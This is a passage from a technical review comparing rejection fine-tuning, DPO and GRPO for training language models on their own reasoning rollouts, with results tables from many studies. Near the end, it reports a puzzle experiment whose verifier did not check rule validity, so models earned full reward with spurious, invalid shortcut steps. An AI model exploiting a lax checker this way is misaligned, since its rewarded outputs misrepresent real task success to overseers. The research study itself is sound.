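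Wu and colleagues then looked at the problems that, under greedy decoding, a later model solved and the first-round model did not. When they sampled the first-round model up to 64 times per problem, it solved nearly all of them. They conclude that later rounds made the model better at selecting answers it could already produce but barely widened the range of problems it could solve. Their evidence supports this, but the gain may still be substantial. A model with a 5 percent success rate on a problem will nearly always solve it at least once in 64 samples, and raising that rate to reliable success would matter a good deal to users.

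The results for the smaller Gemma model fit this picture, with one difference. Its pass@20 rose from 76.0 to 83.0 percent in the first round and then stayed there, at 83.0, 83.2 and 83.2, while pass@1 rose by another five points. Costello and colleagues saw less variety in the outputs, but the model did not lose problems it had been able to solve within 20 attempts. Less variety need not reduce pass@k straight away, because a problem counts as solved whether the model has one way of reaching the answer or five. The verifier seems to be important here, since pass@20 fell to 71.6 when the group trained the same model on unfiltered rollouts, including wrong ones.

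Performance on unfamiliar tests can drop much sooner. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, trained three models on their own correct GSM8K solutions. They then tested them on GSM8K and on two other sets, SAT Math and the simple word problems of MAWPS. The changes in pass@1, in percentage points, were:

| Model | GSM8K | SAT Math | MAWPS |
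|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +9.3 | −18.8 | −11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +5.3 | −15.6 | −9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −4.5 | −25.0 | −4.1 |

The SAT drops look large, but all three figures are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test had only 32 questions. Llama 2's loss would then be six problems. However, all three models also did worse on MAWPS, the other unfamiliar test. The larger Qwen model got worse even on GSM8K. It had already been trained extensively before the experiment, so it may have had little left to learn from imitating its own solutions. Imitation therefore doesn't guarantee even an early gain.

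Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to memorisation because training changed the middle layers most, and by their measure those layers mattered least for mathematical reasoning. This evidence is indirect, since a layer can change a lot without storing particular answers. As a remedy, they averaged the trained model's parameters with those of the original after each round. In a separate comparison on Llama 2, ordinary RFT gained 16.8 points on GSM8K but lost 25.1 on MAWPS, while the averaged model gained 20.5 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MAWPS. Keeping some of the original model evidently protected abilities that the training data did not cover.

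Starting each round from the original model seems to offer less protection against a plateau. Gains shrank both in experiments that did this (Ding et al., Xi et al., Zhong et al.) and in those that continued from the previous round's model (Wu et al., Costello et al.). The new training set still comes from the latest model, so the loss of variety can pass from one round to the next.

Once a model's solutions have narrowed, more rollouts will mostly repeat the common ones. A large sample taken early would preserve more of the rare ones. Giving extra weight to unusual correct solutions should also slow the narrowing, though it requires a way to tell whether two solutions differ in method and not just in wording. New problems of the same type would do little for performance on other types, so a broader range of subjects seems a better choice.

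### Overlong reasoning in newer models

Most of these experiments used models that write fairly short solutions. Zhong and colleagues first taught their Qwen models to reason at length, using 1,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, and then had them generate ten rollouts for each of about 8,300 further MedQA questions. Easy questions still filled most of the training set, and even the 7-billion-parameter model had no correct rollout on more than 500 questions. Sampling more is a doubtful solution for multiple-choice questions, because ten random guesses at a four-option question include a correct one 94 percent of the time, so the additional successes could easily be luck.

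Long solutions also tend to repeat themselves, a problem the short solutions largely avoided. A rollout can repeat the same step several times and still end with the right answer, and RFT then trains the model to copy the repetition. Zhong and colleagues measured the proportion of steps in each solution that were not near-duplicates of other steps. They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on either the most or the least repetitive correct solution to each question. Training on the most repetitive solutions produced longer outputs and lower accuracy than training on randomly chosen ones. Training on the shortest solutions reduced output length but also lowered accuracy, presumably because some of the omitted reasoning was useful.

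The remedy, HSIR, has two parts. The first recovers solutions from failed rollouts in which the model produced the correct answer partway through its reasoning and then abandoned it. HSIR cuts the rollout at that point, has the model answer immediately, and keeps the result if it is correct. The second part uses the model's internal representations to score how varied the steps in each correct solution are, and removes the most repetitive solutions.

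| Average over three Qwen2.5 models and two tests | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Output tokens after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 1,114 |
| HSIR with imitation training | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 896 |

HSIR was about two points better after the first round and 1.6 points better after the third, with fewer training examples. In a one-round test on the smallest model, recovering failed rollouts raised MedQA accuracy from 41.6 to 44.5 percent, while filtering out repetition raised it to 42.7 percent. The filter helped more than recovery on GSM8K. These results suggest that the shortage of solutions matters most on the harder task. However, the recovery step looks for the known answer in the text, so it may sometimes recover a lucky guess.

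HSIR's progress slowed about as quickly as ReST-EM's. It gained 1.5 points in the second round and 0.7 in the third, compared with 1.9 and 0.7 for ReST-EM. Overlong reasoning also doesn't seem to be what stops ordinary RFT from improving, since ReST-EM reduced its average output from 1,536 tokens to 1,114 over the three rounds without any filter. Repetitive reasoning lowers the quality of the training examples, and selecting better examples largely fixes this. More rollouts help only by providing more solutions to choose from, and new problems would lead to the same repetitive reasoning. HSIR's recovery step has a stricter limit, because it can't add a problem to the training set if none of the failed rollouts reaches the right answer at any point.

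## Preference training on stored answers, and what regenerating the data changes

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) trains only on a model's correct rollouts, while DPO also trains on the wrong ones. This could let DPO keep improving the model after imitation has stalled, but its gains are limited if all the preference pairs come from one stored batch of rollouts.

### Why a fixed set of pairs loses force

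Suppose a developer samples eight rollouts per problem from the starting model, pairs a correct one with a wrong one, and runs DPO on those pairs for several passes. Each pair loses influence as the model learns to separate its two answers. With β at 0.1, that influence falls to about 1 percent of its initial strength once the gap in log-probability has widened by 50. For two solutions of 1,000 tokens each, this requires changing each token's probability by only about 2.5 percent on average.

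The pairs stay fixed while the model changes. They record only the starting model's mistakes, some of which the model may no longer make, and they lack any new mistakes or better solutions it can now produce. The set of usable problems is also fixed. A problem with no success in the original eight rollouts contributes nothing, even after training has made it easier, because nobody samples it again.

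DPO can make a model less accurate while the loss falls. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30 percent of the time, the wrong answer from the stored pair 30 percent of the time, and a different wrong answer 40 percent of the time. After training, these figures could be 20, 2 and 78 percent. The loss falls because the right answer is now ten times as probable as the stored wrong one, but accuracy has dropped by a third. Fresh rollouts would reveal the problem, because most would contain the other wrong answer. The verifier would reject it, and training on the new pairs would make it less likely.

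### Coverage and equivalence

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this weakness into a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the stored data represents the texts that a trained model might write. Global coverage requires a constant C such that

P(y | x) / R(y | x) ≤ C

for every problem x, every text y and every possible model P, where R is the model that generated the data. Some possible model writes y every time, so R must give every text a probability of at least 1/C. Probabilities sum to 1, which means that C can't be smaller than the number of possible texts. For answers of just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 10^50.

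Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the best model. Online reinforcement learning needs the bound only for models that stay close to R, because it can measure and penalise drift from R. It measures drift as the average of log(P/R) over texts sampled from the current model, which requires fresh rollouts. In the example with three answers, this penalty would reflect the rise from 40 to 78 percent, which the stored pair does not show.

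No real dataset has global coverage, yet DPO often works. The theorem rules out a guarantee of success but does not predict failure in any particular case. Song and colleagues also point out that moving probability to answers outside the data can help if the stored answers are all mediocre and the network generalises well. They tested a hybrid that combines DPO on stored pairs with a drift penalty computed from fresh, unlabelled rollouts. It did better than plain DPO at summarising posts and on chat benchmarks, so fresh samples can be useful even without new labels. But those tasks are quite different from competition mathematics.

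Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the opposite case, although three of them also worked on the coverage paper. They prove that online and offline preference training give the same result under ideal conditions. The online method they analyse first fits a reward model, a network that scores answers, to stored preferences. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that earns the highest score, with a bonus for variety. The solution is

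P(y | x) proportional to exp( r(x, y) ),

where r is the score. DPO skips the reward model and treats a language model's own log-probabilities as the scores. If the two approaches can express exactly the same set of scoring functions, fitting them to the same data picks out the same function. That function is already the log-probability of some language model, so a perfect reinforcement learning step just returns the model that DPO would have found. With a reference model, the result also requires that the network can represent the best solution. The argument has an intuitive side as well: a reward model can't hold more information about people's preferences than the data it came from, and sampling more text from the language model adds none.

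In practice, online training usually works better than offline training. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained small models to summarise posts, using DPO for both methods. They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A network can then learn to judge answers well from limited data more easily than it can learn to write them, and reinforcement learning narrows the search to models whose answers would rate best under some simple scoring function. They describe this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

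For reasoning problems, there is a more direct reason that fresh data can help. The equivalence applies to scores learned from stored data, but a verifier with an answer key can mark rollouts generated during training. Those marks add new information, unless the "key" is only the model's own majority vote, as in some offline methods. Swamy and colleagues extend their argument to a reward model learned from right-or-wrong labels, but that is different from running the verifier throughout training. Experiments are needed to measure how much the new information helps.

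### The same model with stored and fresh data

Lanchantin and colleagues ran a comparison that the STILL-2 report lacked, keeping the starting model and the problems fixed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 261,000 problems filtered from NuminaMath, a large public collection. The runs differed in how many updates passed before the current model generated new rollouts. They tested the models on 500 problems from MATH, 1,980 held-out NuminaMath problems, and AMC23, a small set from an American high-school competition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 50 rollouts per problem, with the reported standard errors in brackets.

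| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| DPO, new rollouts every 100 updates | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| DPO, new rollouts every 10 updates | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

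Offline DPO helped, but its gain was only 56 percent of online DPO's on Math500 and 44 percent on NuminaMath. The evidence is clearest on NuminaMath because the margins of error are small. Every run with regenerated data beat the offline run on that benchmark by at least 2.4 points. The AMC23 results point the same way, but their margins of error are too large to separate the methods.

The four runs with regenerated data performed similarly. Refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing at every update, even though by the end of each interval the model could have trained on thousands of problems since generating the rollouts. With batches of 64, this schedule means about 40 refreshes per pass through the data. It also removes most of the waiting between generation and training.

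The choice of loss hardly mattered either, as online DPO and GRPO differed by less than a point on every test. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried training on every possible right-wrong pair, mixing the DPO and GRPO losses, and adding an imitation loss on the correct answer, but found no substantial benefit from any of these. The number of rollouts had more effect. GRPO scored 55.7 on Math500 with four rollouts per problem, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with twelve.

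In the mathematics experiments, the DPO runs with fresh data also kept updating the reference model, while the offline run kept the starting model as its reference. Updating the reference lets the model move further from where it started, so it may account for some of the gap between offline and online DPO. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because online DPO also did better in a parallel experiment where every DPO run kept its reference fixed. That experiment used ordinary user requests, with answers scored by a reward model, and online DPO reached a win rate of 83.1 percent on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, compared with 53.2 percent for offline DPO. The mathematics results also come from one starting model, and their standard errors reflect repeated sampling at test time, not repeated training runs.

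The experiment does not settle whether fresh data helps with hard problems. All the methods skipped problems whose rollouts were all right or all wrong, which removed roughly half of each batch in a related run on the same collection. Lanchantin and colleagues do not report how many of the skipped problems were too hard and how many too easy, or break down the test scores by difficulty. The average scores do not show whether fresh data helped mainly with problems the starting model already solved occasionally, or brought into training some that it had failed in all of its first eight rollouts.

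### Several rounds of DPO

Before this comparison, researchers had tried regenerating DPO's pairs over a few rounds. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), Pang, Yuan and colleagues did this with Llama 2 70B, a larger model than most in this literature. In each round, they sampled 30 rollouts for each of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems and built 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Each round continued from the previous round's model and used it as the reference. They also ran the procedure on MATH and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

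In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B. They chose the preference pairs using a second model that scored each reasoning step, and retrained that model every round on judgements from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
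|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, ARC | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |
| Llama 2 70B, MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four mathematics tests | 56.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 65.8 | – |

The pattern resembles RFT's, with 63 to 79 percent of the total gain coming in the first round. The third round still clearly improved the GSM8K score, given a standard error of about 1.1 points on the test's 1,319 problems, but the fourth round's gain of half a point is within the noise. For Qwen, about three quarters of the third-round gain came from Minerva-Math alone.

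Regenerating the preference pairs between rounds improved accuracy more than adding pairs from the starting model. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs from the starting model, one round of training reached 74.8 percent on GSM8K, while two ordinary rounds, with pairs regenerated for the second, reached 78.0 percent. Zhong and colleagues found a similar advantage in RFT when they updated the model between batches.

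On ARC, the number of DPO pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model stopped producing wrong answers to many of the questions. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in later rounds partly to get more wrong answers. On GSM8K, they were short of correct answers, so they added the human-written solution to the correct answers for each problem. Their gains on GSM8K therefore partly reflect human-written solutions to problems the model never solved in 30 rollouts.

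Pang and colleagues added an imitation term to DPO and reached 73.1 percent on GSM8K in the first round, compared with 61.8 percent for plain DPO on the same pairs. On MATH, plain DPO scored 12.4 percent, no better than the untrained model. Plain DPO had reduced the probability of correct solutions along with wrong ones, and the imitation term prevented that. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the same term did not help in their runs with fresher data, which they explain by the lack of a substantial drop in the probability of correct solutions. Frequently regenerating the rollouts may make the choice of loss matter less by correcting the damage a poor loss does. That fits both results, though the models and settings also differ.

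Tu and colleagues took a second experiment further, using a verifier that simply checked answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Its average score on five tests rose from 32.0 to 44.5 in three rounds and then nearly stopped rising. From that point, they compared keeping the sampling temperature at 0.7 with raising it to 1.0 and then 1.2.

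| Average over five tests | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 throughout | 44.5 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 45.5 |
| Temperature raised from round 4 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 47.6 |

These results are at best suggestive support for the 2024 claim. Raising the temperature is a mild form of exploration, and the more varied rollouts appeared to restart progress after it had stalled. But the warmer schedule led by only about 2 points in each of the last three rounds, and two of the five tests, AIME 2024 and AMC23, have just 30 and 40 problems. Those two alone give the average a standard error of about 2.2 points. Scores also fell under both schedules in round seven.

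The best of these models scored 48.2, matching two models that other groups had trained with online reinforcement learning from the same starting point and on the same 8,000 problems. Those two scored 46.9 and 47.7. Training the best model took about a day on four A800 processors, while the online runs took a day on eight A100s and a day and a half on 32 H100s. Tu and colleagues still conclude that DPO lacks exploration and the potential to keep improving over long training.

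The length of a "round" also differs greatly between these two papers. Pang and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 updates before generating new data. The second Qwen experiment used 8,000 problems, which would give about 30 updates per pass with one pair per problem and 256 pairs per batch. Thirty updates is within the range where Lanchantin and colleagues found periodic regeneration as good as fully online training. A claim that offline methods help "in the first rounds" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies how long a round is.

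The gains also depend on the starting model. Tu and colleagues tested a single round of training on pairs chosen by final answer alone. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 56.7 to 63.0, but Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 25.4 to 25.7. Even Qwen's improvement was mostly in reliability, since its greedy score on MATH rose by ten points while its pass@8 stayed at about 88 percent.

### Strong results from a single stored batch

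Several recent papers report that offline training works well for reasoning, including in models that are already strong. Their results are evidence against any general claim that stored answers are of little use. They provide less evidence on whether the benefit fades over successive rounds, because each study generated its data only once.

*Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the smallest improvement in mathematics. The team started with DeepDistill-32B, a model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and trained it for one pass with a DPO variant that reduces the usual bias towards long answers. The data pool held about 67,600 prompts in mathematics, code, science and other subjects before a final round of filtering. The average over five benchmarks rose by 3.3 points, but most of that came from a 10.1-point gain on Arena-Hard,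 a test of general chat requests. AIME 2024 rose from 75.8 to 77.5 percent, and the GPQA science score did not change. Both answers in every preference pair also came from DeepSeek-R1, so the model was still learning from a teacher rather than improving itself.

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, did use the model's own rollouts. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B on 666,000 distilled examples, which brought it to 85.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 84.2 on AIME 2025. They then picked 6,068 questions that tended to need very long solutions and sampled eight rollouts for each. After they dropped questions with all answers right or all wrong, along with overlong correct solutions, 30,215 rollouts remained, about half of them correct. Training maximised

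sum of reward × P(y | x)^(1/T),

where the reward is +1 for a correct rollout and −1 for a wrong one, and T is the number of tokens. The power 1/T turns the probability of the whole text into an average per token, so that long solutions are not at a disadvantage.

After 800 updates on 64 Huawei processors, or about 3.4 passes through the data, the scores were 90.9 and 85.6 percent. Lu and colleagues averaged 32 rollouts per problem, which removes most of the sampling noise. But each test has only 30 problems, and the gains are equivalent to 1.6 problems on one and 0.4 on the other. Answers also became 36 and 53 percent longer, so the model used more computing time on each problem. The result shows that a single stored batch can help a model that already solves most AIME problems. It doesn't show whether fresh data would have done better, because Lu and colleagues did no online run from the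 same starting point. Under the heading "Bounded Performance", they acknowledge that offline training depends on the best examples in the stored set, and they recommend it for models that are already strong.

*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Choi et al., 2025) examines why training on stored rollouts fails when it continues too long. Correct and wrong solutions to the same problem share many steps, so lowering the probability of a wrong solution also lowers the probability of steps that the correct one needs. In the objective that Lu and colleagues used, the push against a wrong rollout weakens as the rollout becomes less probable, but by then the shared steps may already have become less probable too. In a long run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy collapsed abruptly under this plain objective.

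Their remedy, FPA, weakens the updates earlier. It estimates where training is taking the model by extending the change so far, and weights each rollout by its probability under that estimate. Suppose a token in a wrong solution has fallen from 80 to 60 percent and has only one alternative. Extending the change by a further twice its size, measured in the model's raw scores, gives an estimate of 17 percent. FPA uses this lower figure to set the strength of the update, so it lowers the token's probability less forcefully well before that probability reaches 17 percent.

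For each model, Oh and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per problem on 12,000 MATH problems. They did this only once, then compared several losses on the same stored data. The table shows average pass@1 over seven mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Start | RFT | DPO | Plain objective | FPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8 | 40.8 | 47.9 | 46.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
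| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

For Qwen3-4B, scores with the best and worst losses differ by 11 points on identical data. With stored rollouts, the choice of loss can matter as much as using fresh data did in the Llama experiment. Part of the apparent weakness of offline training may be due to DPO. But a better loss does not guarantee a gain, since the Llama model barely improved with any loss.

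On two H200 GPUs, FPA brought Qwen3-4B to about 73 percent on MATH500 in three hours, including an hour to generate the data. DAPO, an online variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until every group contains both right and wrong rollouts, needed about 17 hours to reach a similar score. When Oh and colleagues extended the offline training on the same rollouts, accuracy under the plain objective fell sharply after about 14,000 updates, while under FPA it stayed roughly level.

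## Imitation and reinforcement learning compared on the same problems

Online RFT differs from GRPO mainly in that it discards incorrect rollouts. Several groups have trained the same model with each method, using the same problems and the same verifier. These comparisons are the most direct tests of the 2024 claim because they rule out old data as the reason imitation stops helping.

### An early lead for imitation

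Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the roughly 860,000 problems in NuminaMath. In each iteration, the current model generated four rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, and the researchers updated the model more than once on that batch. They tuned each algorithm separately.

Their strongest form of RFT is RAFT++. Plain RAFT ignores the fact that the model changes slightly with each update on a batch. RAFT++ corrects for this by multiplying the push on each token by the ratio

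current probability of the token / its probability when the model generated it,

and it stops pushing once the ratio passes 1.2. GRPO uses the same ratio and limit, so the two methods differ only in how they treat wrong rollouts and how much weight they give each problem. The table shows average accuracy on MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, with 16 rollouts per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
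|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ achieved 99 percent of GRPO's gain on Qwen and 95 percent on Llama. The 0.2-point gap on Qwen equals one problem in 500, and RAFT++ was slightly ahead on OlympiadBench. Adding the ratio and its limit to plain RAFT made a much larger difference, a gain of 3.8 points on Qwen. Adding the ratio without the limit gave worse results than plain RAFT.

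The training curves differ more than the final scores. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its progress slowed sharply around iteration 100, and GRPO later overtook it. This resembles the pattern in the 2024 claim, but here both methods trained on fresh rollouts sampled in the same ordinary way, so neither stored data nor a special search for rare solutions by GRPO can explain the slowdown.

### Falling entropy

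Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For a choice between two tokens, it is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a 99 percent probability. RAFT++'s entropy fell much faster than GRPO's on both models, and its progress slowed once entropy had settled at a low level, where new rollouts mostly repeat old ones.

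To test this explanation, Xiong and colleagues raised the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 in a Llama run. The limit mainly restricts rare tokens. When it is 1.2, a token with a 1 percent probability gets no further push in that batch after it reaches 1.2 percent, while one at 90 percent can rise to 100. With the higher limit, entropy was more stable and RAFT++ did better late in training than the original version, which is evidence that falling entropy helps cause the plateau. However, the test covers one model, and the improvement is in accuracy on the training problems. They report no final test score for this version, so it is unclear how much of the gap to GRPO it closed.

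Training on wrong answers did not always help. REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, gives each correct rollout a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, without comparing rollouts on the same problem. It scored 53.9 on Qwen and 24.2 on Llama, below RAFT++ on both. Xiong and colleagues then modified it step by step on Llama. Most of the improvement came from dropping problems on which all four rollouts were wrong. On those problems, REINFORCE pushes the model away from all four answers without showing it a correct one. Dropping problems with four correct rollouts had little effect, and so did dividing rewards by their standard deviation.

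GRPO automatically excludes such problems, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that this is its main advantage over REINFORCE. One of their variants does not fit this explanation, because subtracting the group's mean reward also stops all-wrong groups from affecting the update, yet it brought no improvement. Dropping both the all-wrong and the all-right groups raised the scores to 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on Llama, about the same as GRPO.

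### Learning only from successes or only from failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two kinds of feedback more cleanly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems with eight fresh rollouts per problem. One run learned only from correct rollouts and another only from wrong ones. The scores on the MATH test were:

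| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |

Training on correct rollouts alone raised greedy accuracy quickly, but the gains soon levelled off and the other methods did better. Entropy fell rapidly, and when allowed eight attempts per problem, the model solved fewer than it had before training. Training only on incorrect rollouts kept entropy close to its starting level and did not lower pass@256.

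This happens because of how each update changes the raw scores behind the token probabilities. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 50 percent, B 40 percent and C 10 percent, and it samples A. If the rollout is correct, the update changes the three scores in the proportions +0.25, −0.20 and −0.05. B's score falls the most, even if B would have led to an equally good solution. If the rollout is wrong, the signs reverse, and B's score rises the most because B was the most probable alternative. The changes are also smaller when the model is nearly certain of a token, so one mistake does little damage to ordinary grammar or arithmetic.

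This works only if the model has good alternatives to fall back on. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Learning only from failures raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it reaches with the mode switched on. Learning only from successes did not improve pass@1. The model was evidently already capable of the better reasoning, but imitating its own successes reinforced the style it was already using.

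Wrong answers may matter more in larger models. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) learns from them with an imitation loss. If a model solves a problem 25 percent of the time, its output is a mixture of one part correct rollouts and three parts wrong ones. Because this mixture is known, learning the distribution of wrong rollouts also determines the distribution of correct ones. NFT uses this relationship to learn from each wrong rollout which texts the improved model should produce less often. When all rollouts come from the current model and the problems are suitably weighted, its update is mathematically identical to GRPO's.

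On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, online RFT, the imitation method, averaged 48.3 percent over six mathematics tests, compared with 49.5 for GRPO and 51.7 for NFT. On Qwen2.5-32B, which started at 29.6, RFT scored 52.8, NFT 59.2 and the GRPO variant DAPO 59.9. RFT's gain on this model was therefore nearly 80 percent as large as those of the other two methods. Entropy fell under RFT and rose under NFT and DAPO. The gap between RFT and the other methods was wider on the larger model, but this is only suggestive because Chen and colleagues report repeated runs only for the 7-billion-parameter model.

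Chaudhry found a larger gap when training Qwen3-4B-Base on only 100 problems. In each problem, the model must filter and transform a range of integers, then report a result such as a count or a median. RFT had 27 tuning runs and GRPO used a single recipe, but GRPO still scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher, depending on the choice of training problems. On test problems that the starting model had solved at most once in eight rollouts, the RFT models scored 23 to 30 percent, compared with 29 percent for the starting model and 41 to 58 percent for the GRPO models.

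However, this RFT trained only on rollouts from the starting model, and just 595 of the 7,961 correct rollouts in the mixed training set came from hard problems. Three rounds with refreshed rollouts closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. GRPO had refreshed its rollouts 300 times, so the remaining gap still combines the effects of fresher data and learning from failures.

### The same comparison with web agents

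*AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared RAFT++ and GRPO on a very different task, finding information on real websites. The agent, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at screenshots and clicks, types and scrolls. GPT-4o judges whether it succeeded. The test has 1,167 tasks on websites not used in training, and the table shows each run's best success rate.

| Starting model and training | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
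|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, RAFT++ | 46.6 | 27.8 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| Instruct, GRPO | 52.4 | 34.3 | 7.1 | 45.4 |
| Thinking, RAFT++ | 47.3 | 30.0 | 5.2 | 40.5 |
| Thinking, GRPO | 51.8 | 35.1 | 11.3 | 44.4 |

The overall gaps of 6.1 and 3.9 points are well above the standard error of about 1.5 points for this many tasks. Entropy also followed the expected pattern, falling from 0.057 to 0.010 on the Instruct model under RAFT++ but settling near 0.025 under GRPO. The two averages cover different sets of tokens, so they are only roughly comparable. Both runs hit the limit on the ratio for about 0.3 percent of tokens, so the limit is unlikely to have caused the difference. GRPO also learned more per attempt collected, and imitation showed little of the early lead it had in mathematics.

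The size of the gap is less certain than it appears in the table. Bai and colleagues ran each configuration only once. GRPO made eight attempts at each task while RAFT++ made one, and the two losses weighted long attempts differently. Doubling RAFT++'s learning rate substantially improved its test score, but the settings listed for the main Instruct run use the lower rate. An older system that also imitated only successful attempts reached 42.9 percent on the same test, 2.5 points below GRPO. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the contribution of failed attempts.

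### A puzzle with checkable steps

These experiments measure answers and entropy, but they do not show which reasoning steps each method teaches. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied this with an artificial language in which a program can check every step. The language has 20 letters, and each can expand into one to three strings of two to six letters. Every string belongs to only one letter, so the rules also work in reverse. In one version, *a* expands to *qs*, *q* to *nd* and *s* to *iq*. The word *ndiq* therefore contracts to *a* in three steps:

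ndiq → qiq → qs → a.

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions. They then trained it with GRPO or RFT to reduce long words to a target letter. A rollout received a reward of 1 if it had the right format, each step started where the last one ended, and the final letter was the target. The verifier did not check whether the steps obeyed the rules, so a rollout could receive full reward with an invalid step.

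Each rollout had a budget of 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, the shortest solution that applied one rule at a time fit within the budget. At difficulty 2 it was one step too long, at difficulty 3 two steps too long, and so on up to difficulty 5. Training used only the first three levels, with 60 percent of the problems from difficulty 1.

Problems above difficulty 1 therefore require shortcuts. A valid shortcut can merge successive contractions, as in *qiq → a*, or carry out separate ones together, as in *ndiq → qs*. A spurious shortcut, such as *ndi → a*, does not follow from any chain of contractions.

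Before training with GRPO or RFT, the model rarely solved the harder problems. The table shows how many of the 16 test problems at each difficulty it solved at least once.

| Rollouts per problem | Difficulty 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained the starting model separately with GRPO and RFT on the same kinds of problems, using four fresh rollouts per problem and the same batch size, optimiser and penalty for drifting from the starting model. Averaged over three random seeds, RFT's pass@16 rose faster at first, especially on easier problems, and then plateaued. GRPO improved more slowly but was still improving at the end. Its lead was largest on the hardest problems, including some at difficulties 4 and 5, where the starting model had failed in all 1,024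 rollouts. The paper shows these results as curves without final scores, so the exact gap is hard to determine. Whether reinforcement learning lets ordinary language models solve problems they couldn't solve before is a separate dispute.

In the step-by-step records, GRPO's early successes used mostly single contractions. Merged contractions became more common from about iteration 5,000 and overtook single ones around iteration 12,500, as the model increasingly reused shortcuts it had found earlier. RFT also tried plenty of unusual steps but was bad at keeping only the valid ones. It found some valid shortcuts, but fewer than GRPO, and produced many more spurious ones throughout training.

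GRPO developed valid shortcuts earlier and more strongly when the starting model's training had included long runs of consecutive contractions. It did much worse when it started from a control model whose training had included about as many contractions overall but fewer in a row.

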